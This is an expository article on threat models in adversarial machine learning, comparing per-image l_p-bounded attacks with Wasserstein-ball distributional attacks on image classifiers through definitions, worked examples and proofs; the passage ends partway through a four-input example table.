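# Distributional and pointwise threat models in adversarial machine learning: Wasserstein balls and l_p-bounded attacks

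## Adversarial examples, threat models and the Wasserstein distance

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how learned systems behave when someone is trying to make them fail. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Much of the later work concerns images. A claim that a system withstands attack means little unless it specifies what the attacker may do, and for images researchers have used two rules. The more common one limits the change to each image. The other limits a kind of average change over the whole collection, so the attacker may alter a few images heavily and leave most of them alone. That average is a Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

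### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it can be written as a list $x$ of 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Its true label $y$ is one of ten classes, such as "cat" or "truck". A neural network $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ turns $x$ into ten scores, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Accuracy is the share of pictures whose predicted class matches the true label.

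Accuracy is awkward to train on, because it moves in jumps: a tiny change in $\theta$ usually alters no prediction at all. Training therefore works with a loss $L$, a smooth quantity that grows as the network does worse on a picture. The usual choice is cross-entropy. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, which one can read as probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true label. If the network puts 0.9 on the right class, the loss is about 0.11; if it puts 0.1 there, the loss is about 2.30. Writing $P$ for the distribution that labelled pictures come from, training looks for the $\theta$ that minimises

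$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

The distribution $P$ is unknown, so the training images stand in for it, and a separate test set is used to estimate accuracy. An attacker can increase the loss without lowering accuracy by perturbing images that the network already misclassifies. This does not weaken the attack if each image has its own allowance, but if all images share a budget, it leaves less for perturbing images that the network classifies correctly.

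An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts an altered input $x'$ as adversarial if it lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a natural input $x$ and the model misclassifies it. This assumes that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) used gradients to alter handwritten digits and malicious PDF files so that classifiers got them wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial example".

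The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to 0% with changes that had a root mean square of about 0.063 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable to a person, but accuracy was still 51%. Testing with random noise is therefore a poor way to judge how a model will perform against an attacker. Theorists are still trying to explain why the weakness exists, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent attempt.

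### The pointwise threat model

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could replace the picture. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that, for the same reason, attack success rates from different threat models cannot be compared directly.

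The pointwise and distributional threat models share most of their assumptions. In both, the attacker acts after training and does not alter the training data. Any wrong label counts as a success, whereas a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. The attacker also knows the whole network, including its parameters, which researchers call the white-box setting. The models differ in the attacker's capability, meaning how much the attacker may change the inputs.

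In the pointwise model each input has its own limit. Biggio and colleagues already worked this way, with a maximum distance between each attack sample and its original; for a spam filter, they suggested, the limit might be a number of words that the spammer can alter without losing the sense of the message. The now standard formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In the notation used here, the attacker achieves

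$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_r\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big].$$

Because the maximum is inside the expectation, the attacker solves a separate problem for each picture, with the full $\varepsilon$ available every time. If a tenth of $\varepsilon$ is enough to get one picture misclassified, the attacker cannot use the rest on a harder one. A defender who trains against this attacker minimizes the whole expression over $\theta$.

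The symbol $\|\cdot\|_r$ is a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change to one picture. Two norms do most of the work:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i|x'_i-x_i|,\qquad \|x'-x\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(x'_i-x_i)^2}.$$

The $l_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one of the numbers that make up the picture, regardless of how many of them change. The $l_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, so many small changes can have the same norm as one big change.

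A very common budget is $\varepsilon=8/255$ in the $l_\infty$ norm. An ordinary 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value by up to eight of those whole-number steps, provided that the result stays between 0 and 1. A budget can be interpreted only if the scale is known. In a well-known demonstration, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used a budget of .007, which was the smallest step of an 8-bit image after that network's conversion to real numbers. On the scale from 0 to 1, the same step is 1/255, or about .004.

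Budgets in different norms are also hard to compare, because each can permit changes that the other forbids. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within an $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255, but the $l_2$ length of that change is $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255$, or about 1.74, which exceeds an $l_2$ budget of 0.5. That $l_2$ budget would still let the attacker change a single value by 0.5, half the brightness range, which the $l_\infty$ budget forbids.

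### Moving piles of earth

The distributional model requires a distance between whole collections of pictures. The idea goes back to a problem the French mathematician Gaspard Monge considered in 1781. As Peyré and Cuturi (2018) retell it in *Computational Optimal Transport*, a worker with a shovel has to turn a pile of sand into another pile of the same volume and a prescribed shape, with as little effort as possible. The two piles represent probability distributions $P$ and $Q$, and the distance between them is the effort of the best plan. Computer vision researchers therefore call it the earth mover's distance.

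A coupling, or transport plan, records how much sand goes from each starting place to each destination. Formally, it is a joint distribution $\pi$ over pairs $(z,z')$ in which the starting points $z$ follow $P$ and the end points $z'$ follow $Q$. For finitely many places, it is a table with one row for each starting place and one column for each destination. Each row must add up to the amount of sand that was at that starting place, and each column to the amount that should end up at that destination. Sand from one place may go to several destinations, which Monge's original formulation did not allow. Leonid Kantorovich introduced this splitting in 1942. Without it, there may be no plan between two piles that are concentrated at different numbers of points.

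Write $\Pi(P,Q)$ for the set of all couplings and $d$ for the distance between two places. For $1\le p<\infty$, the Wasserstein distance is

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The infimum (for present purposes, the smallest value) is there because a wasteful plan, one that carts sand back and forth, should not make two similar piles look far apart. The exponent $p$ sets how heavily long trips weigh in the average. As $p$ grows, the longest trip comes to dominate, and in the limit nothing else counts:

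$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,d(z,z').$$

The essential supremum is the length of the longest trip, except that trips carrying no mass do not count.

An example in Auricchio, Loli and Veneroni (2025), in *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance*, is small enough to do by hand. Put all the mass of $P$ at the point 1 on a line. Let $Q$ have half its mass at 1 and half at 2. Everything starts from the same place, so only one plan exists: half the mass stays and half travels a distance of 1. Then

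- $W_1=\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 1=0.5$
- $W_2=\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot 0^2+\tfrac12\cdot 1^2}\approx 0.71$
- $W_\infty=1$

and in general $W_p=2^{-1/p}$. The distance never falls as $p$ rises, and *Introduction to Optimal Transport Theory* (2010) derives this for any pair of distributions from a standard inequality between averages. A budget of 0.6 would therefore permit the move from $P$ to $Q$ under $W_1$ and forbid it under $W_2$ and $W_\infty$. For the same $\varepsilon$, a smaller $p$ means a freer attacker.

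Under a Wasserstein budget with finite $p$, the attacker can move each input further by changing fewer of them. Suppose that one picture in a hundred moves a distance $D$ and the other ninety-nine stay fixed. This uses $D/100$ of the budget under $W_1$, $D/10$ under $W_2$ and the full $D$ under $W_\infty$. With the common budget of 8/255 and $p=2$, the attacker could change every colour value in that one picture by up to 80/255, nearly a third of the brightness range.

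### The distributional threat model

Classification data consist of pictures with labels, and this calls for some care about what "distance" means. If relabelling were free, the attacker could leave every pixel as it was, swap "cat" for "dog" in the data, and ruin any classifier at no cost. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, rule this out with the distance

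$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x-x'\|_r+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\},$$

where the last term is zero if the labels agree and infinite if they do not. Any plan that carries some mass from one label to another then has infinite cost, so every distribution within a finite distance of $P$ has the same proportion of each class as $P$. The rule protects the label in the data file. It does not guarantee that a picture which has moved a long way still shows what its label says, a worry that hardly arises when no picture may move by more than a small $\varepsilon$.

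With this distance inside $W_p$, the distributional attacker achieves

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

The maximum is now outside the expectation. The attacker picks a whole new distribution $Q$ from the Wasserstein ball, the set of all distributions within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, and the network is evaluated on inputs from $Q$. If we measure accuracy instead of loss, the worst case is the adversarial accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all $Q$ in the ball. An actual attack finds one $Q$ in the ball, which may not be the worst one, so the accuracy under that attack is an upper bound on the adversarial accuracy.

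A defender who chooses $\theta$ to minimise the worst-case expected loss is doing Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation. This is a branch of a subject that Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace to a 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, brought it to neural networks by treating the usual training against pointwise attacks as a special case. Their training algorithm keeps a separate, adjustable perturbation budget for each example. In parallel, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the fixed radius with a penalty on moving the data distribution. If the network is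 smooth and the penalty is high enough, the worst perturbation is easy to compute.

For a finite set of $N$ pictures the limit takes a concrete form. Staib and Jegelka show that, up to an error that shrinks as $N$ grows, the attacker may as well move each picture $x_i$ to a single new picture $x'_i$, subject to

$$\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|x'_i-x_i\|_r^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon.$$

There are two indices here, and they are easy to mix up. The inner one, $r$, measures movement within one picture, across its pixels. The outer one, $p$, averages those movements across pictures. Take two pictures of two pixels each, and let the attacker change the pixels of one picture by 0.3 and 0.4 and leave the other picture alone. The left-hand side then comes to:

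| | $r=2$ | $r=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| $p=2$ | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| $p=\infty$ | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With $p=\infty$ the average turns into the largest single movement, and the limit is the pointwise one again.

Notation varies between papers. The $p$ in "$l_p$-bounded" is nearly always the index of the norm on a single image, written $r$ above and $q$ by Staib and Jegelka. Bai and colleagues use $\delta$ for the budget. Sinha and colleagues typically use the squared distance as their cost without taking the square root, so a radius of $\rho$ in their paper corresponds to a $W_2$ budget of $\sqrt\rho$.

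## Why distributions with different supports can be close in Wasserstein distance

The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that contains all of its probability. For a test set of 10,000 different pictures, the support is 10,000 points in the space of all possible pictures. If an attacker raises one colour value in one picture by a single step, the new picture is almost certainly not one of those points, so the support changes. A distributional threat model for images therefore needs a distance that can be small between distributions with different supports. Two standard ways of comparing distributions do not meet this requirement.

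The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

It runs from 0 to 1. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is an average of log ratios,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\Big[\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\Big],$$

where $q$ and $p$ are the probabilities or densities of $Q$ and $P$. It is infinite if $Q$ puts any probability where $P$ puts none. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ usually changes its value, so it is not a distance in the strict sense.

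### Point masses and parallel lines

Put all the mass of $P$ at the point 0 on a line and all the mass of $Q$ at $a>0$. The event "the point is 0" has probability 1 under $P$ and 0 under $Q$, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. The KL divergence is infinite in both directions. For the Wasserstein distance there is only one plan, which carries everything a distance $a$, so

$$W_p(P,Q)=(a^p)^{1/p}=a$$

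for every finite $p$, and $W_\infty=a$ too. As $a$ falls from 1 to 0.001, the Wasserstein distance falls with it. The other two stay where they are until $a$ is exactly 0. *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026) uses this pair to explain why anyone would want a new distance, and *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) calls total variation too crude for distributions that have mass at single points.

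Total variation and KL divergence depend on how much probability each distribution assigns to each region of the input space, but not on how far apart those regions are. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that both stay the same if the metric on the inputs changes. Total variation equals $W_1$ when every move between distinct points has a transport cost of 1, however short the move.

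The same thing happens with distributions that are spread out. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) compares the uniform distributions on two parallel segments, one from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and the other shifted horizontally by $\theta$. The segments share no point when $\theta\neq0$, so the total variation distance is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite in both directions. The Wasserstein distance is only $|\theta|$. Sliding every point straight across moves it a distance $|\theta|$, and no transport plan can move any point less, because each point on one segment is at least $|\theta|$ from each point on the other. This argument works for every $p$, including $p=\infty$.

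Arjovsky and colleagues studied networks that generate pictures from random numbers. The pictures such a network can produce form a thin sheet in the space of all pictures, and this sheet is unlikely to overlap much with the real data. If training minimised total variation or KL divergence, a network at $\theta=0.1$ would score no better than one at $\theta=10$, and the score would not show which way to adjust $\theta$. *Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling* (Bottou, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2017) concludes that these criteria are better suited to adjusting probabilities than to matching supports.

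Arjovsky and colleagues also show that, on a bounded space, if the KL divergence between a sequence of distributions and its target shrinks to 0, so does the total variation distance, and if total variation shrinks to 0, so does $W_1$. Neither converse holds. The second implication holds because we can turn $P$ into $Q$ by leaving the probability they share in place and moving only the rest. If no two points are further apart than $D$, this gives $W_1(P,Q) \le D\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$.

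The ranking does not hold for $W_\infty$, which depends only on the longest distance any mass moves. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives an example in which all the mass starts at 0 and a share $1/n$ of it moves to 1. Total variation and $W_1$ are both $1/n$, but $W_\infty$ is 1 for every $n$.

### Three balls around a test set

Let $\hat P$ be a test set of $N$ different labelled pictures, each with probability $1/N$. Every distribution at a finite KL divergence from $\hat P$ consists of the same pictures with new weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$, and

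$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)=\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\log(Nw_i).$$

A KL-divergence ball around the empirical distribution contains no altered pictures, whatever its radius, because the attacker can only reweight the existing ones. This can still lower accuracy. If a classifier is right on 95% of the pictures, putting all the weight on the other 5% brings its accuracy down to 0 at a divergence of $\log 20$, or about 3.0. But the classifier already got those pictures wrong, so the attack produces no new errors.

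A total variation ball does allow new pictures. With a radius of 0.01, the attacker can replace 100 pictures in 10,000 with any others. Kuhn and colleagues relate this ball to Huber's contamination model from robust statistics, in which a fixed fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary source. A replacement counts the same toward the radius whether it differs from the original by one step in one colour value or is pure noise. The attacker would need a radius of 1 to change all 10,000 pictures, even invisibly, and a ball of that radius contains every distribution.

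Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence does not solve the problem. The ball $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,Q)\le\rho$ requires $Q$ to keep some weight on every original picture, but the rest can go anywhere. Moving a share $\eta$ of the mass off the test set gives a divergence of $-\log(1-\eta)$ wherever that mass ends up. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, list as one shortcoming of such divergences that the amount of probability that can move does not depend on how extreme its destination is.

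Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability mass must move. Suppose the attacker changes each picture $x_i$ in the test set to some $x'_i$ with $\|x'_i-x_i\|_r\le\varepsilon$ and keeps the label. Moving each original to its altered copy is a valid transport plan that moves no mass farther than $\varepsilon$. So, for every $p$, the Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original test set contains every test set altered this way. The table compares three changes to a set of 10,000 pictures, with the $l_\infty$ norm as the distance between pictures.

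| Change | KL$(Q\,\Vert\,\hat P)$ | TV | $W_1$ | $W_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour value in every picture moves by 1/255 | infinite | 1 | at most 0.004 | at most 0.004 |
| Noise with the same label replaces one picture | infinite | 0.0001 | at most 0.0001 | up to 1 |
| All weight goes to the 5% that the classifier gets wrong | 3.0 | 0.95 | infinite if the class proportions change | infinite if the class proportions change |

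The last row shows that a Wasserstein ball is not simply a larger KL ball, since a KL ball may well contain reweightings that change the class proportions.

KL divergence can also mislead when it is finite. Gao and Kleywegt compare the grey-level histograms of three versions of a photograph: the true image, a low-contrast copy recorded by a poor camera, and a version too dark to make out. Measured from the recorded copy, the KL divergence is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL ball around the recorded copy that contains the true image also contains the dark one. $W_1$ reverses the order, with a distance of 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one. Gao and Kleywegt chose this single example to make the point, and grey levels favour $W_1$ because the difference between two of them roughly matches how different they look.

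*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods* (Staib and Jegelka, 2019) objects that Wasserstein balls have nearly always been based on some variant of Euclidean distance, which may suit images badly. Shifting a sharply textured photograph sideways by one pixel makes little difference to a viewer but can be a large move in the $l_2$ norm. A Wasserstein distance based on that norm can therefore also be large between sets of images that look almost the same.

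### What reweighting does to classification

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved that training a classifier against a reweighting attacker largely fails to make it more robust. They studied balls defined by f-divergences, a family that includes KL divergence and total variation, and allowed only distributions that put no mass outside the support of the training distribution. The attacker can therefore only raise the weight of some examples and lower that of others.

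Their first theorem shows that, as long as the worst-case error rate is below 100%, one classifier has a lower worst-case error rate than another exactly when it has a lower ordinary error rate. Every mistake counts the same, so the attacker moves weight from correct examples to incorrect ones, and the amount it can move depends only on the share of mistakes. With a KL radius of 0.5, an ordinary error of 5% becomes a worst case of about 38%, and 10% becomes about 50%. These figures don't depend on which examples the classifier gets wrong, or on how narrowly it gets the others right. Over a Wasserstein ball, two classifiers with the same 5% error can have very different worst cases, because one may have many correctly classified pictures close to its decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes.

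The other two theorems cover training, which uses a surrogate loss instead of the error rate. If the learner knows the true distribution and can choose any function, then for common losses such as cross-entropy, robust training leads to the same predictions as the best classifier for the original distribution, at least wherever the worst-case distribution has mass. With finite data and a restricted model that has a single real-valued output, any stationary point of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. That steeper loss may provide real robustness in regression, where training and testing use the same loss, but not necessarily in classification, where testing counts errors.

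Hu and colleagues' experiments fit the theory. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets with a KL radius of 0.5, and the robust version had a higher average test error than ordinary training on all eight, though on one the gap was only 0.1 percentage points. On MNIST the error rose from 10.0% to 11.5%. By the first theorem, the robust version's worst-case error under reweighting was also higher. They had more success when they limited the attacker to reweighting whole groups of examples, such as classes. On a dataset of letters, this cut the worst-case error over group reweightings from 36.6% to 22.5%, while ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. Reweighting can therefore be a sensible model of a changing mix of cases, but it is a poor model of an attacker who edits images.

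### A sample and the distribution behind it

The problem of supports also arises without an attack. Let $\hat P_n$ be the empirical distribution of $n$ points drawn from a continuous distribution $P$. The set of drawn points has probability 1 under $\hat P_n$ and probability 0 under $P$, since a continuous distribution gives no probability to single points. The total variation distance between them is therefore 1, and $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P_n)$ is infinite, however large $n$ is. No KL ball of finite radius around $\hat P_n$ therefore contains $P$. Although 8-bit images are discrete, the divergence is still infinite if $P$ gives positive probability to any image missing from the sample.

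A Wasserstein ball centered on a discrete distribution can contain a continuous distribution $P$. For example, let $P$ be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and place $n$ equal masses at the midpoints of $n$ equal subintervals. The optimal transport plan spreads each mass evenly over its own subinterval. The mass moves an average distance of $1/(4n)$ and a maximum distance of $1/(2n)$, so with 100 points $W_1=0.0025$ and $W_\infty=0.005$. Random samples are less evenly spaced, but the $W_1$ distance between their empirical distribution and $P$ also tends to 0 as $n$ grows. This convergence is slow when the data have many dimensions.

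Staib and Jegelka point out that if a ball around the sample contains the true distribution with 95% probability, the worst expected loss over the ball is an upper bound on the true expected loss with the same confidence. A KL ball cannot provide a guarantee this way because it lacks the true distribution, along with all the unseen inputs on which a classifier might fail. Sinha and colleagues favour Wasserstein balls for a similar reason, describing them as allowing, "in a sense", robustness to unseen data. KL balls can still provide guarantees in other ways. Kuhn and colleagues describe a result by Lam (2019) for the ball with the arguments of the KL divergence swapped. If its radius shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, its worst-case loss gives the least conservative confidence bound in the limit of large samples, even for continuous data.

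### Close distributions, opposite accuracies

A small Wasserstein distance does guarantee something about the loss, provided that the loss changes gradually. A function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if $|g(z)-g(z')|\le L\,d(z,z')$ for all $z$ and $z'$, so that it never changes faster than $L$ per unit of distance. For any coupling $\pi$ of $P$ and $Q$,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[g]-\mathbb{E}_Q[g]\big|=\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g(z)-g(z')]\big|\le L\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[d(z,z')].$$

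Choosing the cheapest coupling gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[g]-\mathbb{E}_Q[g]\big|\le L\,W_1(P,Q).$$

If $L=10$ and $W_1=0.01$, the expected losses differ by at most 0.1. Since $W_1\le W_p$, the bound also holds with any other $W_p$ in place of $W_1$. No smaller multiple of $W_1$ works for all functions with Lipschitz constant $L$, because the largest difference over these functions is exactly $L\,W_1$. This follows from the Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, which Arjovsky and colleagues use to train their networks. Using the bound to certify a neural network requires a usable value of $L$ for that network.

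Accuracy has no such constant. Bai and colleagues write it as $P(S)$, where $S$ is the set of labelled pictures that the network classifies correctly. $P(S)$ is the expected value of a function that equals 1 on $S$ and 0 elsewhere, and this function jumps from 1 to 0 at the decision boundary.

Suppose every input is a real number with true label "positive", and a classifier predicts "positive" when $x>0$ and "negative" otherwise. Under $P$ all inputs equal $a/2$, and under $Q$ they all equal $-a/2$, where $a>0$. Then $W_p(P,Q)=a$ for every $p$, but accuracy is 100% under $P$ and 0% under $Q$, no matter how small $a$ is. The cross-entropy loss $\log(1+e^{-x})$ has Lipschitz constant 1, and with $a=0.01$ it is about 0.691 under $P$ and 0.696 under $Q$. The probability the classifier assigns to the correct label falls from just over one half to just under it, which barely affects the loss but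 reverses every prediction.

Total variation, by contrast, bounds the loss of accuracy for every classifier. Since $S$ is an event, the definition gives $|P(S)-Q(S)|\le\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, so a total variation distance of 0.01 can lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. No distance can provide this guarantee and also treat every slightly altered test set as close, because slight alterations can take a classifier from 100% accuracy to 0%. Under a Wasserstein budget, the loss of accuracy depends on the classifier, particularly on how much of the data lies near its decision boundary.

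## What proofs establish about how the two threat models are related

The pointwise threat model is the case $p=\infty$ of the distributional one. For finite $p$ and the same radius, the distributional attacker can do everything the pointwise attacker can, and usually more. If the attacker aims to cause errors, one can calculate exactly how much more, because the best attack depends only on how far each input lies from the nearest input that causes an error.

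### Equality at $p=\infty$

Write $g(x,y)=L(f_\theta(x),y)$ for the loss on a labelled picture and

$$g_\varepsilon(x,y)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_r\le\varepsilon}g(x',y)$$

for the worst loss within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. The pointwise attacker achieves $\mathbb{E}_P[g_\varepsilon]$. The claim is that

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[g]=\mathbb{E}_P[g_\varepsilon].$$

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) informally describes the $W_\infty$ ball as the set of distributions produced by moving each point by at most $\varepsilon$. This description makes the claim plausible. The proof has two parts.

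*The left side is at least as large as the right.* For every labelled picture $(x,y)$, let $T(x,y)$ be a worst picture within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Replacing each $x$ by $T(x,y)$ and keeping its label gives a new distribution $\hat Q$ with $\mathbb{E}_{\hat Q}[g]=\mathbb{E}_P[g_\varepsilon]$. This replacement is a transport plan that moves no mass further than $\varepsilon$, so $\hat Q$ is one of the distributions on the left.

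*The left side is no larger than the right.* Take any $Q$ with $W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$. As Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, point out, this holds exactly when some coupling $\pi$ of $P$ and $Q$ moves no mass further than $\varepsilon$, except for a part with probability zero. Under $\pi$, every picture $x$ therefore ends at some $x'$ with the same label and $\|x'-x\|_r\le\varepsilon$, where the loss is at most $g_\varepsilon(x,y)$. Averaging over $\pi$ gives

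$$\mathbb{E}_Q[g]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[g(x',y')]\le\mathbb{E}_\pi[g_\varepsilon(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_P[g_\varepsilon].$$

The plan $\pi$ may split the mass at one picture among several destinations. Splitting does not allow a higher expected loss here, because the same maximum bounds the loss at each destination.

The argument assumes that $g_\varepsilon$ has a well-defined expectation and that the pictures $T(x,y)$ can be chosen consistently enough for $\hat Q$ to be a probability distribution. Neither assumption holds automatically, because $g_\varepsilon$ is a maximum over uncountably many pictures. Pydi and Jog show that enlarging a set with a well-defined probability by $\varepsilon$ in every direction can produce a set whose probability is not normally defined, and they report that neglecting such details has led to incorrect proofs. Their proof extends the probability measure to more sets, and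 the equality then holds for any loss that standard probability theory can handle. If the loss is also upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point is never below the values it approaches nearby, the attacker has a best map $T$. Cross-entropy on a network with continuous layers meets this condition, as does the count of errors if a tie between the true label and another counts as an error.

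*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) had earlier proved the equality for an attacker who may choose each altered picture at random. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) proved it for risk measured by counting errors.

### What a finite $p$ adds

Since $W_p$ never exceeds $W_\infty$, every distribution in the $W_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is also in the $W_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$. A supremum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so

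$$\mathbb{E}_P[g_\varepsilon]\le\sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[g].$$

Staib and Jegelka prove this inequality directly from the map $T$. If $T$ moves no image by more than $\varepsilon$, the average of the $p$-th powers of the distances moved is at most $\varepsilon^p$.

If the expected loss stays below some level throughout the $W_p$ ball, it therefore also stays below that level under pointwise attack with the same $\varepsilon$. A bound on the loss under pointwise attack does not, in general, carry over to the $W_p$ ball.

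Staib and Jegelka's inequality does not prove that the distributional model is strictly stronger when $p$ is finite, although Bai and colleagues cite it for that claim. For some losses, the inequality is an equality. Suppose that inputs are real numbers and the loss is $10x$. The pointwise attacker adds $\varepsilon$ to every input and raises the expected loss by $10\varepsilon$. This loss has Lipschitz constant 10, so its expected value cannot change by more than $10\,W_1(P,Q)$, and no attacker in a $W_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ can raise it by more than $10\varepsilon$. A shared budget helps only if the same amount of perturbation raises the loss more on some inputs than on others. This is nearly always the case when the loss counts errors, because moving an input part of the way to the decision boundary does not change the count.

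### Flipping the nearest inputs first

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, work out the distributional attacker's best plan when the aim is to cause as many errors as possible. The plan depends on the distance to misclassification,

$$D(x,y)=\inf\{\|x'-x\|_r:\ f_\theta\text{ misclassifies }x'\text{ with respect to }y\}.$$

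The distance $D$ is zero if the classifier already gets $x$ wrong, and infinite if no possible input with label $y$ would be an error. Ties count as errors, so for a continuous network the nearest error exists whenever $D$ is finite. "Flipping" an input means moving it to its nearest error.

Let $v(x,y)$, between 0 and 1, be the share of the probability at $(x,y)$ that ends up at an error. Each bit of that probability has to travel at least $D(x,y)$, and the cheapest way to arrange it is to send the share $v$ straight to the nearest error and leave the rest where it is. The attacker's problem becomes

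$$\max_{0\le v\le1}\ \mathbb{E}_P[v]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_P[v\,D^p]\le\varepsilon^p.$$

Ho-Nguyen and Wright limit an expected cost to a budget. For a $W_p$ ball, the cost is the $p$-th power of the distance and the budget is $\varepsilon^p$.

This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which we maximize the total value of items, or parts of items, within a weight limit. Here every input has the same value per unit of probability, and its weight per unit is $D^p$. The attacker therefore does best to flip inputs in increasing order of distance until the budget runs out, and may flip only part of the last input's probability.

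Ho-Nguyen and Wright reach the knapsack through a general dual formula, but a direct argument confirms that the greedy plan is best. Suppose that the greedy plan $v^*$ uses up the budget at distance $t>0$, so that $v^*=1$ where $D<t$ and $v^*=0$ where $D>t$. Let $v$ be any other permitted plan. Then

$$(v^*-v)(t^p-D^p)\ge0$$

for every input, since both factors are nonnegative where $D<t$ and neither is positive where $D>t$. Taking expectations and rearranging,

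$$t^p\big(\mathbb{E}_P[v^*]-\mathbb{E}_P[v]\big)\ge\mathbb{E}_P[v^*D^p]-\mathbb{E}_P[vD^p]\ge\varepsilon^p-\varepsilon^p=0.$$

No other plan produces more errors. If the budget is large enough to flip every input at a finite distance, the greedy plan flips them all, and no further errors are possible.

### An example with four inputs

Suppose four equally likely inputs are at distances 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3 from misclassification, and $\varepsilon=1$. The pointwise attacker can flip only the two inputs at 0.5, so accuracy is 50%. Under $W_1$, flipping an input adds a quarter of its distance to a total that can be at most 1. Under $W_2$, it adds a quarter of its squared distance, and the limit is also 1.

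| Distance to misclassification | Cost under $W_1$ | Cost under $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.5625 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
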